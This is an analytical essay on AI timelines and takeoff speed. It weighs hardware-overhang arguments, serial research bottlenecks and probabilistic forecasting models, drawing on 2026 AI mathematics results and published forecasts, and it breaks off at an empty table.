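In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and over 60 times the average pace of that period. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) that on 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and that a computer had checked the main result.

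Part of this speed came from working on separate problems in parallel, which is the easiest kind of work to divide. Someone with enough computers can start on 4,000 problems at once, because few of them depend on another's solution. The speed is therefore little evidence about λ for any single problem, since 4,000 copies of the model working on one conjecture might have solved it no sooner than one copy.

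Within each problem, however, a proof is a chain of reasoning. In cases where OpenAI used a single prompt, nobody guided the model between steps. Some of the problems solved that autumn had occupied mathematicians for decades. People may have overlooked a fairly short proof, in which case the model's advantage was searching more widely. Or the proof may have needed a long series of new ideas, which the model worked through quickly.

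Some evidence supports the second explanation. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. If AI were mainly searching widely, one might expect its share to be higher, since a single counterexample can refute a conjecture. The October release also included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Under either explanation, AI took months at most to solve problems that had held people up for decades. This is strong evidence that machines can shorten the time serial thought takes, at least for the problems they solved. The roughly 3,600 problems that the model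 did not advance may need longer chains of reasoning, or theorems that nobody has proved yet.

The results are harder to reconcile with some predictions that AI would struggle at the frontier of research. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a project in which people have to make every decision that is new to the AI. If such decisions make up a tenth of the work, adding agents can make the project at most ten times as fast. In mathematics, though, an AI can sometimes start with only the statement of a problem, and a computer can often check the result. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code for such a check. However, Liang expects tasks with clear tests of correctness to be the easiest to automate. The model's limit also assumes that people must make the decisions that are new to the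 AI, so it would not apply to fully automated research.

Research in other fields can involve waits that proving a theorem does not. As Liang notes, a drug would still need years of clinical trials even if an AI system designed it in seconds. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that progress will speed up more in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development. It argues that plentiful AI labour would still help the slower fields by reanalysing old data, replacing some experiments with simulations and choosing the rest more carefully. Those methods could reduce the number of experiments on the critical path, but the evidence from mathematics does not show by how much.

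AI research needs experiments as well as thought, so the mathematics results do not carry over to it directly. Suppose AI made the thinking in AI research 60 times as fast but left every training run as long as before. Research would go about nine times as fast if thinking had taken up 90% of the critical path, but not quite twice as fast if it had taken up half.

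## The argument that a late arrival means a fast takeoff

Slow experiments could hold back human-level AI for years, no matter how fast researchers think. In October 2010, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued at a conference in Munich that a delay in developing the software would make takeoff faster. They were answering writers who forecast the date of human-level AI from the growth of computing power.

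### The hardware argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec made several such forecasts. In his 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he estimated that computers were a million times less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, and thought engineers could close the gap in ten years. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines to have the brain's processing power in the 2020s. To get from a date for the hardware to a date for AI, he claimed that AI performance tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers.

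Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) bases the most compelling argument for runaway progress on "Solomonoff's law", named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Under this law, the speed of AI systems would double two years after they reach human level. If those systems do the research, the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the whole series would add up to four years.

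The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge was more careful about software. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that intelligent machines would probably require hardware as powerful as a brain. He also expected the software to take many false starts and experiments, so the machines would probably arrive only after hardware had overtaken the brain.

Sandberg summed up the common argument in a blog post the day after the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010):

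1. Moore's law will make human-level processors cheap by, for example, 2040.
2. Once such processors are cheap, human-level AI will follow within 30 years.
3. That AI will set off an intelligence explosion.

It follows that an intelligence explosion will happen by 2070. The abstract of Shulman and Sandberg (2010), *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, gives different dates and leaves out the intelligence explosion. In the abstract, the software probably follows the hardware within two decades, and human-level AI probably arrives before 2060. Two decades before 2060 is 2040, so both versions fit the same date for the hardware but differ on how long the software takes.

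Sandberg found the first step pretty plausible and the third moderately so. Critics such as the philosopher David Chalmers usually attacked the second, because someone can own a powerful computer without knowing how to program it. The economist Robin Hanson had raised a similar objection in an exchange between Hanson and Moravec (1998). Hanson wrote that if a field is limited by a lack of knowledge, there is no particular reason to expect AI's abilities in it to keep pace with computing power.

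### From slow software to a sharp takeoff

Shulman and Sandberg took this criticism seriously and asked what would follow if it were right. Their argument has five premises:

1. Human-level AI needs both enough computing power and the right software, so it arrives when the later of the two is ready.
2. The software depends on inventions and experiments that extra researchers cannot speed up much.
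3. Hardware keeps improving while the software is unfinished.
4. Once the software exists, more hardware means more effective intelligence, because it can run more copies of the AI, faster copies or larger versions.
5. More effective intelligence makes an intelligence explosion bigger and faster.

If the software comes last, the world will already have much more computing power than one human-level AI needs. This surplus, called a hardware overhang, allows a sharp takeoff. For example, if computing power doubles every 18 months and the software is ready 15 years after the hardware, there will be enough computing power to run about a thousand AIs where there was once enough for one.

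If the software is easy, a project builds the AI as soon as it can afford the computing power. Sandberg expected such a project to need something like a top supercomputer or Google's servers, with little left over for extra copies. Takeoff would then start at about the pace of hardware improvement, or roughly a hundredfold in ten years at the same doubling time. He concluded that takeoff would be gradual if the AI arrived early and sharp if it arrived late, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth takeoff.

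Someone who becomes more confident that software research is serial should therefore put less probability on human-level AI arriving soon and, according to the 2010 argument, more probability on a fast takeoff once it arrives. The probability of a fast takeoff within the next ten years could still fall, because it requires human-level AI to arrive in that time.

Sandberg worried that most societies would be unprepared for a sharp takeoff after decades of disappointment. He suggested building institutions in advance, but doubted that anyone would maintain them to guard against something that seemed unlikely. He also considered slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to do that. Another option was to speed up brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and simulating it. But if neuroscience turned out to be the slow part, computing hardware would accumulate during that wait too.

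### Whether software was the limit

Much of the 2010 talk concerned the second premise. Sandberg reported that better hardware had allowed large improvements in chess, computer vision and text processing, but that the link between hardware and performance was weak in many fields and new software often brought bigger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

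Better software has greatly reduced the compute needed to play chess well, but by far less than a billionfold. Hippke's Alignment Forum post *Measuring hardware overhang* found that newer chess programs need about a hundredth of the compute of older ones to play at the same strength, a gain equivalent to ten years of hardware improvement. The modern program Stockfish, running on a personal computer from 1994, can match Deep Blue, the supercomputer that beat the world champion in 1997.

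The billionfold comparison is also weaker than it looks. The philosopher David Thorstad argues, according to a summary of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, that exponential growth in computing power has historically brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If every tenfold increase adds one fixed step of ability, a billionfold increase adds nine steps. Hardware could then have driven most of the progress even if the gains looked disappointing. By the same arithmetic, a thousandfold surplus of computing power when human-level AI arrives would make a larger version only three steps more capable, though the surplus could still be used to run a thousand copies.

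AI researchers may not have had access to much of that hardware, either. Moravec complained in 1978 that the field was using computers that were less powerful than they had to be. He raised the shortage of computing power again in his reply to Hanson.

After 2010, developers spent far more on compute, which tested how much hardware matters. At the rates Genewein and colleagues give, higher spending and cheaper chips together multiply compute by about 550,000 in ten years and account for slightly more than half of the growth in effective compute. During that expansion, AI went from recognising objects in photographs to leading part of a laboratory's research. Hardware therefore mattered much more than the record to 2010 suggested.

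*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecasting model by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, comes with a review of older methods, which concludes that people who forecast from the brain's computing power did surprisingly well compared with their contemporaries. Their record was still uneven, as Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. In most runs of the model, software accounts for most of the remaining progress.

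Software may not be a separate cause. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* presents evidence that some algorithmic improvements reach their full value only in large systems. A commenter on *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026) goes further and asserts, without a measurement, that more than 90% of algorithmic progress results from growing compute. If the claim is mostly right, software is late largely because hardware is late, and hardware can't advance far without software improving too.

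The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows how much compute good algorithms can save once someone has found them. According to Epoch AI, its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But those hours don't include the experiments behind the algorithms, some of which other companies had run on much larger clusters. We therefore can't infer much from this example about how much compute it takes to find such algorithms.

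The second premise could still hold for the last part of the progress to human-level AI. Kokotajlo names two limitations of current AI that seem especially plausible to him, one in learning continuously after training and the other in learning from small amounts of data. If overcoming either one takes a long chain of inventions, hardware could accumulate in the meantime, as Shulman and Sandberg described. Kokotajlo also thinks AI research might speed up dramatically even if both limitations remain.

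Sandberg's argument about an early arrival has a separate problem. He assumed that the first human-level AI would use almost all the computing power its builders could afford, but the chips that train a modern model can run a great many copies of it. Even an early arrival would therefore come with surplus computing power, and the takeoff might not be gradual.

### Whether hardware would keep improving

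The third premise requires hardware to keep improving until the software arrives. Compute per dollar has grown for six decades, which is good evidence that it will keep growing for the next ten years but weaker evidence for the next forty. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) points out that hardware progress may become much harder as chips approach the limits of present technology, and that this matters more if human-level AI is far off. The size of the surplus also depends heavily on the growth rate. Over twenty years, compute per dollar would multiply by thousands at 50% a year, but by less than seven at 10%.

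Spending is even less reliable. In 2010, people bought faster chips for offices, phones and games, whether or not AI was progressing. Much of the recent growth in spending comes from companies that expect AI to be profitable. If AI fell short of their expectations for twenty years, they would probably stop buying chips, so the kind of delay that creates a surplus would also slow the surplus's growth.

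People would also use some of the surplus before human-level AI arrived, which would tend to shorten the wait. If human-level AI can't be trained by about 2035, Davidson expects there will be enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing systems. Developers could automate AI research sooner by using that power for longer reasoning, or for making many attempts and keeping the best. He thinks this alone could easily bring human-level AI forward by about five years.

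None of this removes the surplus, because a ten-year delay at anything like present rates of growth would still leave far more computing power than there is today. But the difference in computing power between an arrival after 15 years and one after 40 may be much smaller than a steady exponential suggests.

### The same delays after human-level AI

Shulman and Sandberg's argument works only if a serial bottleneck delays human-level AI and then matters much less once the AI exists. Whether it would matter less depends on what caused the delay.

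In Solomonoff's law, the first doubling takes 24 months, and later doublings take less time because faster AI can do all of the work faster. If part of the 24 months were instead spent waiting for experiments or factories, and that wait stayed the same, no doubling could be shorter than the wait.

| Doubling of speed | No waiting | 6 months of waiting | 12 months of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
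| Second | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Third | 6 | 10.5 | 15 |
| Fourth | 3 | 8.3 | 13.5 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 7.1 | 12.8 |
| Eventually | approaches 0 | approaches 6 | approaches 12 |

Progress explodes if there is no waiting, but with 12 months of waiting it settles into a fairly smooth pace of one doubling a year, twice the original rate.

Serial bottlenecks limit how much a hardware overhang can speed up takeoff. Suppose the surplus hardware lets the first AI researchers think a thousand times as fast as people. With no waiting, the first doubling takes less than a day. With 12 months of waiting, it takes slightly more than 12 months, and further hardware cannot bring it below 12. If the surplus instead provides a thousand times as many researchers at ordinary speed, and each step of their thinking depends on the one before, the first doubling still takes 24 months.

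The form of the computing surplus matters as much as its size. Chip makers mostly add parallel operations, so a surplus makes it easier to run more copies of an AI than to run each copy faster. Extra copies speed up research that can be divided among them, but running each copy faster can also shorten reasoning that has to be done in sequence.

| Source of delay | Faster AI researchers | More AI researchers at ordinary speed |
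|---|---|---|
| A chain of ideas, each building on the last | Shrinks | Stays |
| A rare idea that anyone might have | Shrinks | Shrinks, if they think differently enough |
| Designing and programming experiments | Shrinks | Shrinks where the work divides |
| Running one long experiment | Stays | Stays, unless they find a way to split it |
| Agreeing on what to do next | Shrinks | May grow |
| Training students, waiting for sceptics to retire | Mostly disappears | Mostly disappears |
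| Building chip factories | Mostly stays | Mostly stays |

Sandberg gave three reasons why AI research was slow, and they fall in different rows. One was that the necessary inventions are very rare. Rarity alone isn't a serial bottleneck, because a thousand times as many people searching independently should find a rare idea in about a thousandth of the time. If rarity was the main cause, AI copies would help a great deal. But then the 20-fold rise in computer scientists should have helped too, and Sandberg saw little sign that it had.

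He also thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten. That could be true even without a serial chain. With a parallelization exponent of 0.5, and ideas that get no harder to find, the larger group would achieve about a third as much as the smaller one. Whatever the cause, a group of AI copies would lose some productivity in the same way.

His last reason was that experiments take time to design and run, and researchers can't move ahead until they have the results. Faster minds design experiments in less time but don't make them run faster, though they might need fewer experiments if they chose them better.

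Sandberg himself saw that limits could remain. He asked what would most limit the speed at which intelligence amplifies itself. His candidates were economic growth, investment, gathering evidence by experiment, software complexity, available hardware, bandwidth and light-speed signal delays. Ben Goertzel and Richard Loosemore quote his list in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, to argue that an intelligence explosion could get past such limits. But most of the items concern money, machines or the physical world, which faster thinking does not automatically change.

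New limits could also appear. Trammell thinks methods for dividing and coordinating research have usually improved fast enough that research effort was the scarce input. Automation could quickly make effort abundant, and coordination would then become scarce. A field in which extra researchers have always helped might then have more than it could use. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats a persistent limit, the shortage of compute for experiments, as the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. A hardware overhang would relieve that shortage but would not shorten a single long run.

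Defenders of the 2010 argument can reasonably reply that human-level AI may be late because one invention is missing at the end of a long chain. After that invention, using the spare hardware requires no others, because running more copies is simple and training a larger version takes one long wait instead of many. Sandberg also counted more copies as more effective intelligence. By that measure, a late arrival brings a jump in effective intelligence almost at once, even if the AI then improves slowly.

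The reply establishes that there would be a sudden jump, but not that fast growth would continue afterward. A late human-level AI might do the work of millions of people within weeks and cause great upheaval, then take years to produce a much better successor because every improvement has to wait for training runs and new factories. Most of that takeoff would count as smooth if measured by growth in capability.

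So a late but smooth takeoff is coherent, though it requires long waits that delay AI research both before and after human-level AI, and a surplus that does little to shorten them. Someone who expects AI late because human researchers are slow to have or accept ideas can't defend a smooth takeoff as easily, since faster minds would shorten both delays. The mathematics results of late 2026 strengthen the case that thinking time would shrink, but they don't change the expected waits for experiments.

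*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* sketches a scenario of this kind. AI systems begin to improve their own successors, which is called recursive self-improvement (RSI), but takeoff does not come until two decades later because the systems learn slowly and growth in compute slows. One reader objected that technology has been speeding up for a long time and asked why everything should slow down so much. That is a fair question for anyone who relies on several delays at once.

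Some forecasters now adjust their estimates for this objection. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project reports that takeoff in its model became somewhat slower once it included the time needed to train new models. One of the forecasters suspected that the model still left out other serial steps, and so set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of the simulations. The same forecaster also set a maximum of two, five or ten years, each in a quarter of the simulations, because AI would probably speed up hardware production too. These limits reflect a view that unknown serial steps make a takeoff of a few weeks less likely but give little reason to expect one lasting several decades.

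### Early and fast, or late and fast

Fifteen years after the Munich talk, Greenblatt and Lifland came close to the opposite conclusion. They wrote in their discussion of the slow company that shorter timelines tend to be evidence of a faster takeoff. If four years of progress take AI from its 2025 level to full automation of AI research, then another four years' worth must be a very large gain, and automated researchers might achieve it within one year. If reaching full automation takes forty years instead, four more years' worth is a modest step.

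*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* shows the same pattern. In 17% of all its simulations, improving research judgement alone would make each doubling of research speed take less than about 0.7 times as long as the last. The share is 35% among simulations in which superhuman coding arrives in 2027. This is partly because when automation speeds up research a lot before full automation, it usually does so afterwards too. But the forecasters also assumed a link between how fast AI improves at coding and how fast it improves at research judgement, so some of the correlation comes from that assumption.

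Davidson reaches a similar result by varying how much compute it takes to train human-level AI. He measures takeoff from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, so his takeoff ends at human-level AI instead of starting there. Lowering the median compute requirement by a factor of 100,000 makes human-level AI arrive earlier and raises his estimated chance of a takeoff shorter than three years from about 50% to about 70%.

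But when he holds the difficulty of human-level AI fixed, the relationship reverses, and shortening takeoff by two years delays human-level AI by about three years. In a slow takeoff, moderately capable AI appears earlier and has more time to help with research, so human-level AI arrives sooner than in a fast takeoff, where people have to do more of the work alone. This is a second reason, separate from spare hardware, why a late arrival and a fast takeoff can go together.

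Greenblatt and Lifland ask what we could infer from an early arrival about how hard AI research is, while Shulman and Sandberg ask what happens to hardware during a delay. These are different questions, so both views can be right, as the invented figures below show.

| | Arrival without extra delay | Arrival after ten years' extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI research is easy to speed up | 2030, takeoff lasts 2 years | 2040, takeoff lasts 1 year |
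| AI research is hard to speed up | 2050, takeoff lasts 8 years | 2060, takeoff lasts 4 years |

Within each row, the later arrival has the faster takeoff because more hardware has accumulated, while within each column the earlier arrival does because research is easier. Someone who sees human-level AI arrive in 2030 learns that the first row is correct and should expect a fast takeoff. If a government delays development by ten years while chips keep improving, which corresponds to moving from left to right in the table, takeoff becomes even faster.

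If a serial bottleneck delays human-level AI, the takeoff that follows could be fast or slow. A bottleneck that is mostly slow human thought largely disappears once human-level AI arrives, and by then hardware is plentiful, so takeoff is fast. Long experiments would keep slowing research after that point, so a bottleneck made up mostly of them leads to a slower takeoff. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how research time divides between thinking and waiting for experiments.

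Kokotajlo's own model links early arrival with fast takeoff, but he wasn't sure this link was right. Part of him thought that takeoff should be extremely fast after a long wait, because so much compute would have piled up. He added that the first methods to reach human level would probably waste compute, leaving room for quick improvement. In December 2025 his median date for an AI that could fully automate AI research was 2031. That is earlier than the date Sandberg used as an example for the arrival of cheap human-level processors, so by the 2010 argument such an AI would count as early and its takeoff should start gradually. Lifland nevertheless gave a 60% chance that AI would go from fully automating coding to far surpassing the best human experts in less than three years.

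The distinction between evidence and cause matters most to anyone trying to influence when human-level AI arrives. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that shorter timelines seemed more likely to lead to a slower takeoff because there would be less spare compute. Like the rows of the table, this is a claim about cause, so the correlation that Greenblatt and Lifland describe doesn't refute it. But it depends on how much compute exists at the time. The LessWrong post *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* objects that Altman was also trying to expand the world's supply of chips, and its author later noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Buying chips may make human-level AI arrive sooner, but it also adds to the hardware available when it does, so an earlier arrival wouldn't necessarily mean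 less spare compute.

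## What serial steps do to the forecast date

AI companies can hire more researchers and buy more chips, but how much sooner that would bring human-level AI depends on what drives progress. If research moves at the same pace however many people do it, a forecaster only needs to count years. If progress depends on total effort or on compute, a year in which these grow quickly brings more progress than an ordinary year.

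### Years, researchers or compute

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, calculated how much this choice matters. The forecast is what someone would predict if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since learned only how much labour and compute went into the field and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson's definition of AGI also requires that it cost no more than a human doing the same work.

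Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. The central estimate for the first year is 1 in 300, a judgement based on how long other ambitious technologies took. Each failure then lowers the estimate slightly, so that after n failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + n). By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, which makes the next year's chance 1/364. The chance of failing in all 16 years up to the end of 2036 is

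363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379

so the chance of AGI by then is 16/379, or about 4%.

Davidson then changes what counts as a trial. One version counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. Research effort in the United States has typically grown by about 4.3% a year, while AI research grew by about 11%, so AI has more trials per year than an ordinary field. Another version counts each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run.

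| What counts as a trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Switching from years to compute raises the central estimate from 4% to about 10%. The rest of the increase to 15% comes mostly from giving some weight to a later starting date, which leaves fewer failures to count. The compute estimate also averages two guesses about spending on the largest training run in 2036, $100 million and $100 billion. Training GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for hardware, it would pass $100 million within four years of GPT-3, so the lower guess was much too cautious. With the higher guess alone, the central estimate is 20%.

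Counting calendar years is the closest of the three to assuming that research is serial. But the 1 in 300 already reflects some growth in research effort, because effort was also growing for the technologies Davidson used for comparison.

Davidson also tested a model in which AGI takes ten steps that researchers must complete in order. In this model, success is very unlikely in the early decades. But if both models give the same chance of success in the first hundred years, the ten-step model's yearly chance overtakes the simple model's after about 50 years, and the two then stay within a factor of about two. This is because the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain, and there might be only one. Believing that AI research is sequential therefore does little to delay the forecast unless the forecaster also believes that several slow steps remain.

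### Five discoveries in a row

Suppose human-level AI needs five more discoveries, each of which depends on the one before. At today's level of effort, each would take six years on average, and later discoveries are no harder than earlier ones. For a given level of effort, the chance of making the next discovery in a given month doesn't depend on how long people have already been looking. Research effort doubles every three years.

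If extra effort doesn't help, the average wait is 5 × 6 = 30 years. The chance of arrival within ten years takes three steps to calculate:

1. Measure the next ten years of research in years at today's pace. If extra effort doesn't help, the answer is 10. Otherwise the pace after t years is 2^(λt/3) times today's, where λ is the parallelization exponent. Adding this up over ten years gives 3/(λ ln 2) × (2^(10λ/3) − 1), which is 16.4 if λ is 0.4 and 39.3 if λ is 1.
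2. Divide by six to get m, the average number of discoveries that this much research would produce.
3. The number of discoveries follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counting random events. The chance of at least five is 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24).

| | Research in ten years, at today's pace | m | Chance of arrival within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra effort doesn't help | 10 years | 1.67 | 3% |
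| λ = 0.4 | 16.4 years | 2.74 | 14% |
| λ = 1 | 39.3 years | 6.55 | 78% |

The discoveries come in the same order in every row, and the rows differ only in whether adding people can shorten the wait for each discovery.

Whether the discoveries must come in order matters too. If extra effort doesn't help but researchers can pursue all five at the same time, the chance of having them all within ten years is 35% instead of 3%, and the average wait is under 14 years. A single discovery with an average wait of 30 years has a 28% chance of coming within ten, because researchers need to be lucky only once rather than several times in a row.

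A serial step makes little difference if it is much shorter than the forecast period. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* treats finding a training method that avoids slow, step-by-step learning as a requirement, and gives developers only a 40% chance of finding one. A commenter objected that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years. An AI that learned no faster could still finish well before 2043, so serial learning time might not be an obstacle. This objection works for one round of learning, but it would be weaker if developers needed several rounds, each starting from the results of the last.

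### The spread of dates

The same calculation gives the years by which the chance of arrival reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra effort doesn't help | 14.6 years | 28.0 years | 48.0 years |
| λ = 0.4 | 9.2 years | 13.8 years | 18.3 years |
| λ = 1 | 6.4 years | 8.7 years | 10.8 years |

The 10% and 90% dates are 33 years apart if extra effort doesn't speed up research, but only about four years apart if λ is 1. Growing effort reduces the delay from bad luck, because a discovery that needs twice as much work as expected takes less than twice as long if the workforce is doubling in the meantime.

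Misjudging the difficulty also shifts the date less when extra effort speeds up research. If each discovery takes 12 years of today's effort instead of 6, the median wait rises from 28 years to 56 when extra effort doesn't help, but only from 8.7 years to 11.4 with λ at 1. Someone who thinks research is serial should therefore expect a later date and be much less sure of it.

Real forecasters are also unsure how many discoveries remain and how long each will take. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts is a reason to forecast a wide range of dates. He cites Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its most likely year is 2028, but the forecast chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 10% to 90% range runs from 2027 to some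 time after 2050. Slow serial steps would put the arrival in this long tail of late dates.

### Funding booms and slowdowns

A funding boom brings human-level AI closer only if the extra effort can speed up the remaining steps. The table below gives the median wait for the five discoveries at different funding levels.

| | Effort stays at today's level | Effort doubles every three years | Effort rises tenfold at once, then doubles every three years |
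|---|---|---|---|
| Extra effort doesn't help | 28 years | 28 years | 28 years |
| λ = 0.4 | 28 years | 13.8 years | 7.7 years |
| λ = 1 | 28 years | 8.7 years | 2.2 years |

In the first row, neither the boom nor an end to growth changes the forecast. In the last row, a freeze on effort adds 19 years. A forecaster who expects an early arrival because effort is growing fast therefore has to watch whether investors keep funding it. The 2.2 years in the last row is probably too short even for an optimist, since it allows about five months per discovery and a single large training run can take three months or more.

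*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines the opposite extreme from a serial limit, in which compute drives all progress. It uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the AI can complete at a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon for 50% success doubled about every seven months, while compute grew at a steady rate.

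In the model, compute improves AI both through larger training runs and through experiments on algorithms. In the long run, algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of compute for experiments, where β is the difficulty exponent. Both rates of improvement are proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if that growth rate halves, the time horizon takes 14 months to double instead of seven.

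Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay for an 80% success rate is seven years. Later milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues checked their model by comparing language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms barely vary with size. A single relationship between compute and time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within each group of results, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model used its training compute. This supports the link between training compute and ability, though the researchers don't consider two families decisive. The comparison doesn't test the claim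 that compute alone sets the pace of research on algorithms.

That claim matters a great deal because, if better algorithms depend on a chain of ideas that extra compute can't shorten, a slowdown would cause less delay than the model predicts, and a boom would save less time. The model also assumes that new compute improves AI immediately, without waiting for a training run to finish, and it leaves out the possibility that AI researchers make up for scarce compute by using it better.

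### What a year without arrival should teach

In Davidson's simple model, each year without AGI slightly lowers the estimated chance that it arrives the next year. After 64 years without AGI, the yearly chance has fallen from 1/300 to 1/364, and ten more would lower it only to 1/374. A more optimistic starting point leads to larger corrections. Someone who began at 1/100 would be at 1/200 after a century without AGI.

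In the five-discovery example, years passing without human-level AI can have the opposite effect. Suppose extra effort doesn't help, and the forecaster can see only whether human-level AI exists. At the start, it has a 3% chance of arriving within ten years. If ten years pass without it, the chance that it arrives in the next ten rises to 22%, because researchers have probably made one or two of the discoveries by then.

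Both effects are reasonable, and they reflect different uncertainties. Failure to solve the problem so far is evidence that it is harder than expected, but if the problem consists of steps, the time spent on it is also progress.

Forecasters can learn much more about whether research is serial by tracking intermediate discoveries, which they can usually see, than by waiting for the last one. They might know, for example, whether AI systems can keep learning after training, which Kokotajlo considers a possible obstacle. Suppose all five discoveries are equally easy to recognise, and ten years pass without any of them. The chance of this is 19% if extra effort doesn't help, 6% if λ is 0.4 and about 0.14% if λ is 1. A decade with no discoveries is therefore about 130 times as likely if extra effort doesn't help as it is if λ is 1. For a decade without human-level AI, the ratio is only 4.5.

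*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. They seem to have been influenced more by evidence about the speed of AI progress than by the passing of another year.

### Combining the possibilities

Nobody knows λ for the remaining steps, so a forecaster has to combine several possibilities. Davidson gave 30% weight to each of the three ways of counting trials and 10% to AGI being impossible. After adjusting the weights for the failures up to 2020, he got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

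For the five discoveries, suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that extra effort doesn't help, a 30% chance that λ is 0.4 and a 10% chance that it is 1.

| | Weight | Chance within ten years | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra effort doesn't help | 60% | 3% | 1.7 points |
| λ = 0.4 | 30% | 14% | 4.3 points |
| λ = 1 | 10% | 78% | 7.8 points |
| Total | 100% | | about 14% |

The fastest hypothesis has a tenth of the weight but accounts for more than half of the chance of arrival within ten years. Moving another 10 percentage points of weight to it from the serial hypothesis would raise that chance to 21%. So two people can agree that research is probably serial and still give very different odds of arrival within ten years, because one of them gives the fastest hypothesis slightly more weight. The median date is about 19 years away and depends much more on the slower hypotheses.

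Averaging λ first would hide this. The weighted average is 0.22, which gives a chance of 7%, half the correct figure. The forecaster has to calculate a probability under each hypothesis and then average the results.

If ten years pass without human-level AI, the forecaster should multiply each weight by the chance of no arrival under that hypothesis, then rescale all three to add up to 100%. The serial hypothesis rises from 60% to about 68%, and the fastest hypothesis falls from 10% to 2.5%. The chance of arrival in the following ten years is now about 46%, even though the forecaster is more confident that research is serial. Some of the discoveries have probably happened, and if λ is 0.4, research now moves about 2.5 times as fast as it did at the start.

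### Forecasts made in 2026

Forecasters in 2026 disagree about dates partly because they are forecasting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about an especially demanding milestone. To meet it, a commercial AI system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times what people cost. The panel, which answered in April and May, included AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests).

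The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including that chance lowers the experts' probabilities to roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their overall median would fall in the late 2050s.

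In a November debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reported that Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation was 2040. Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, helped estimate λ for chess software. Earlier that month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) had written that he now expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, whereas earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away.

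| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
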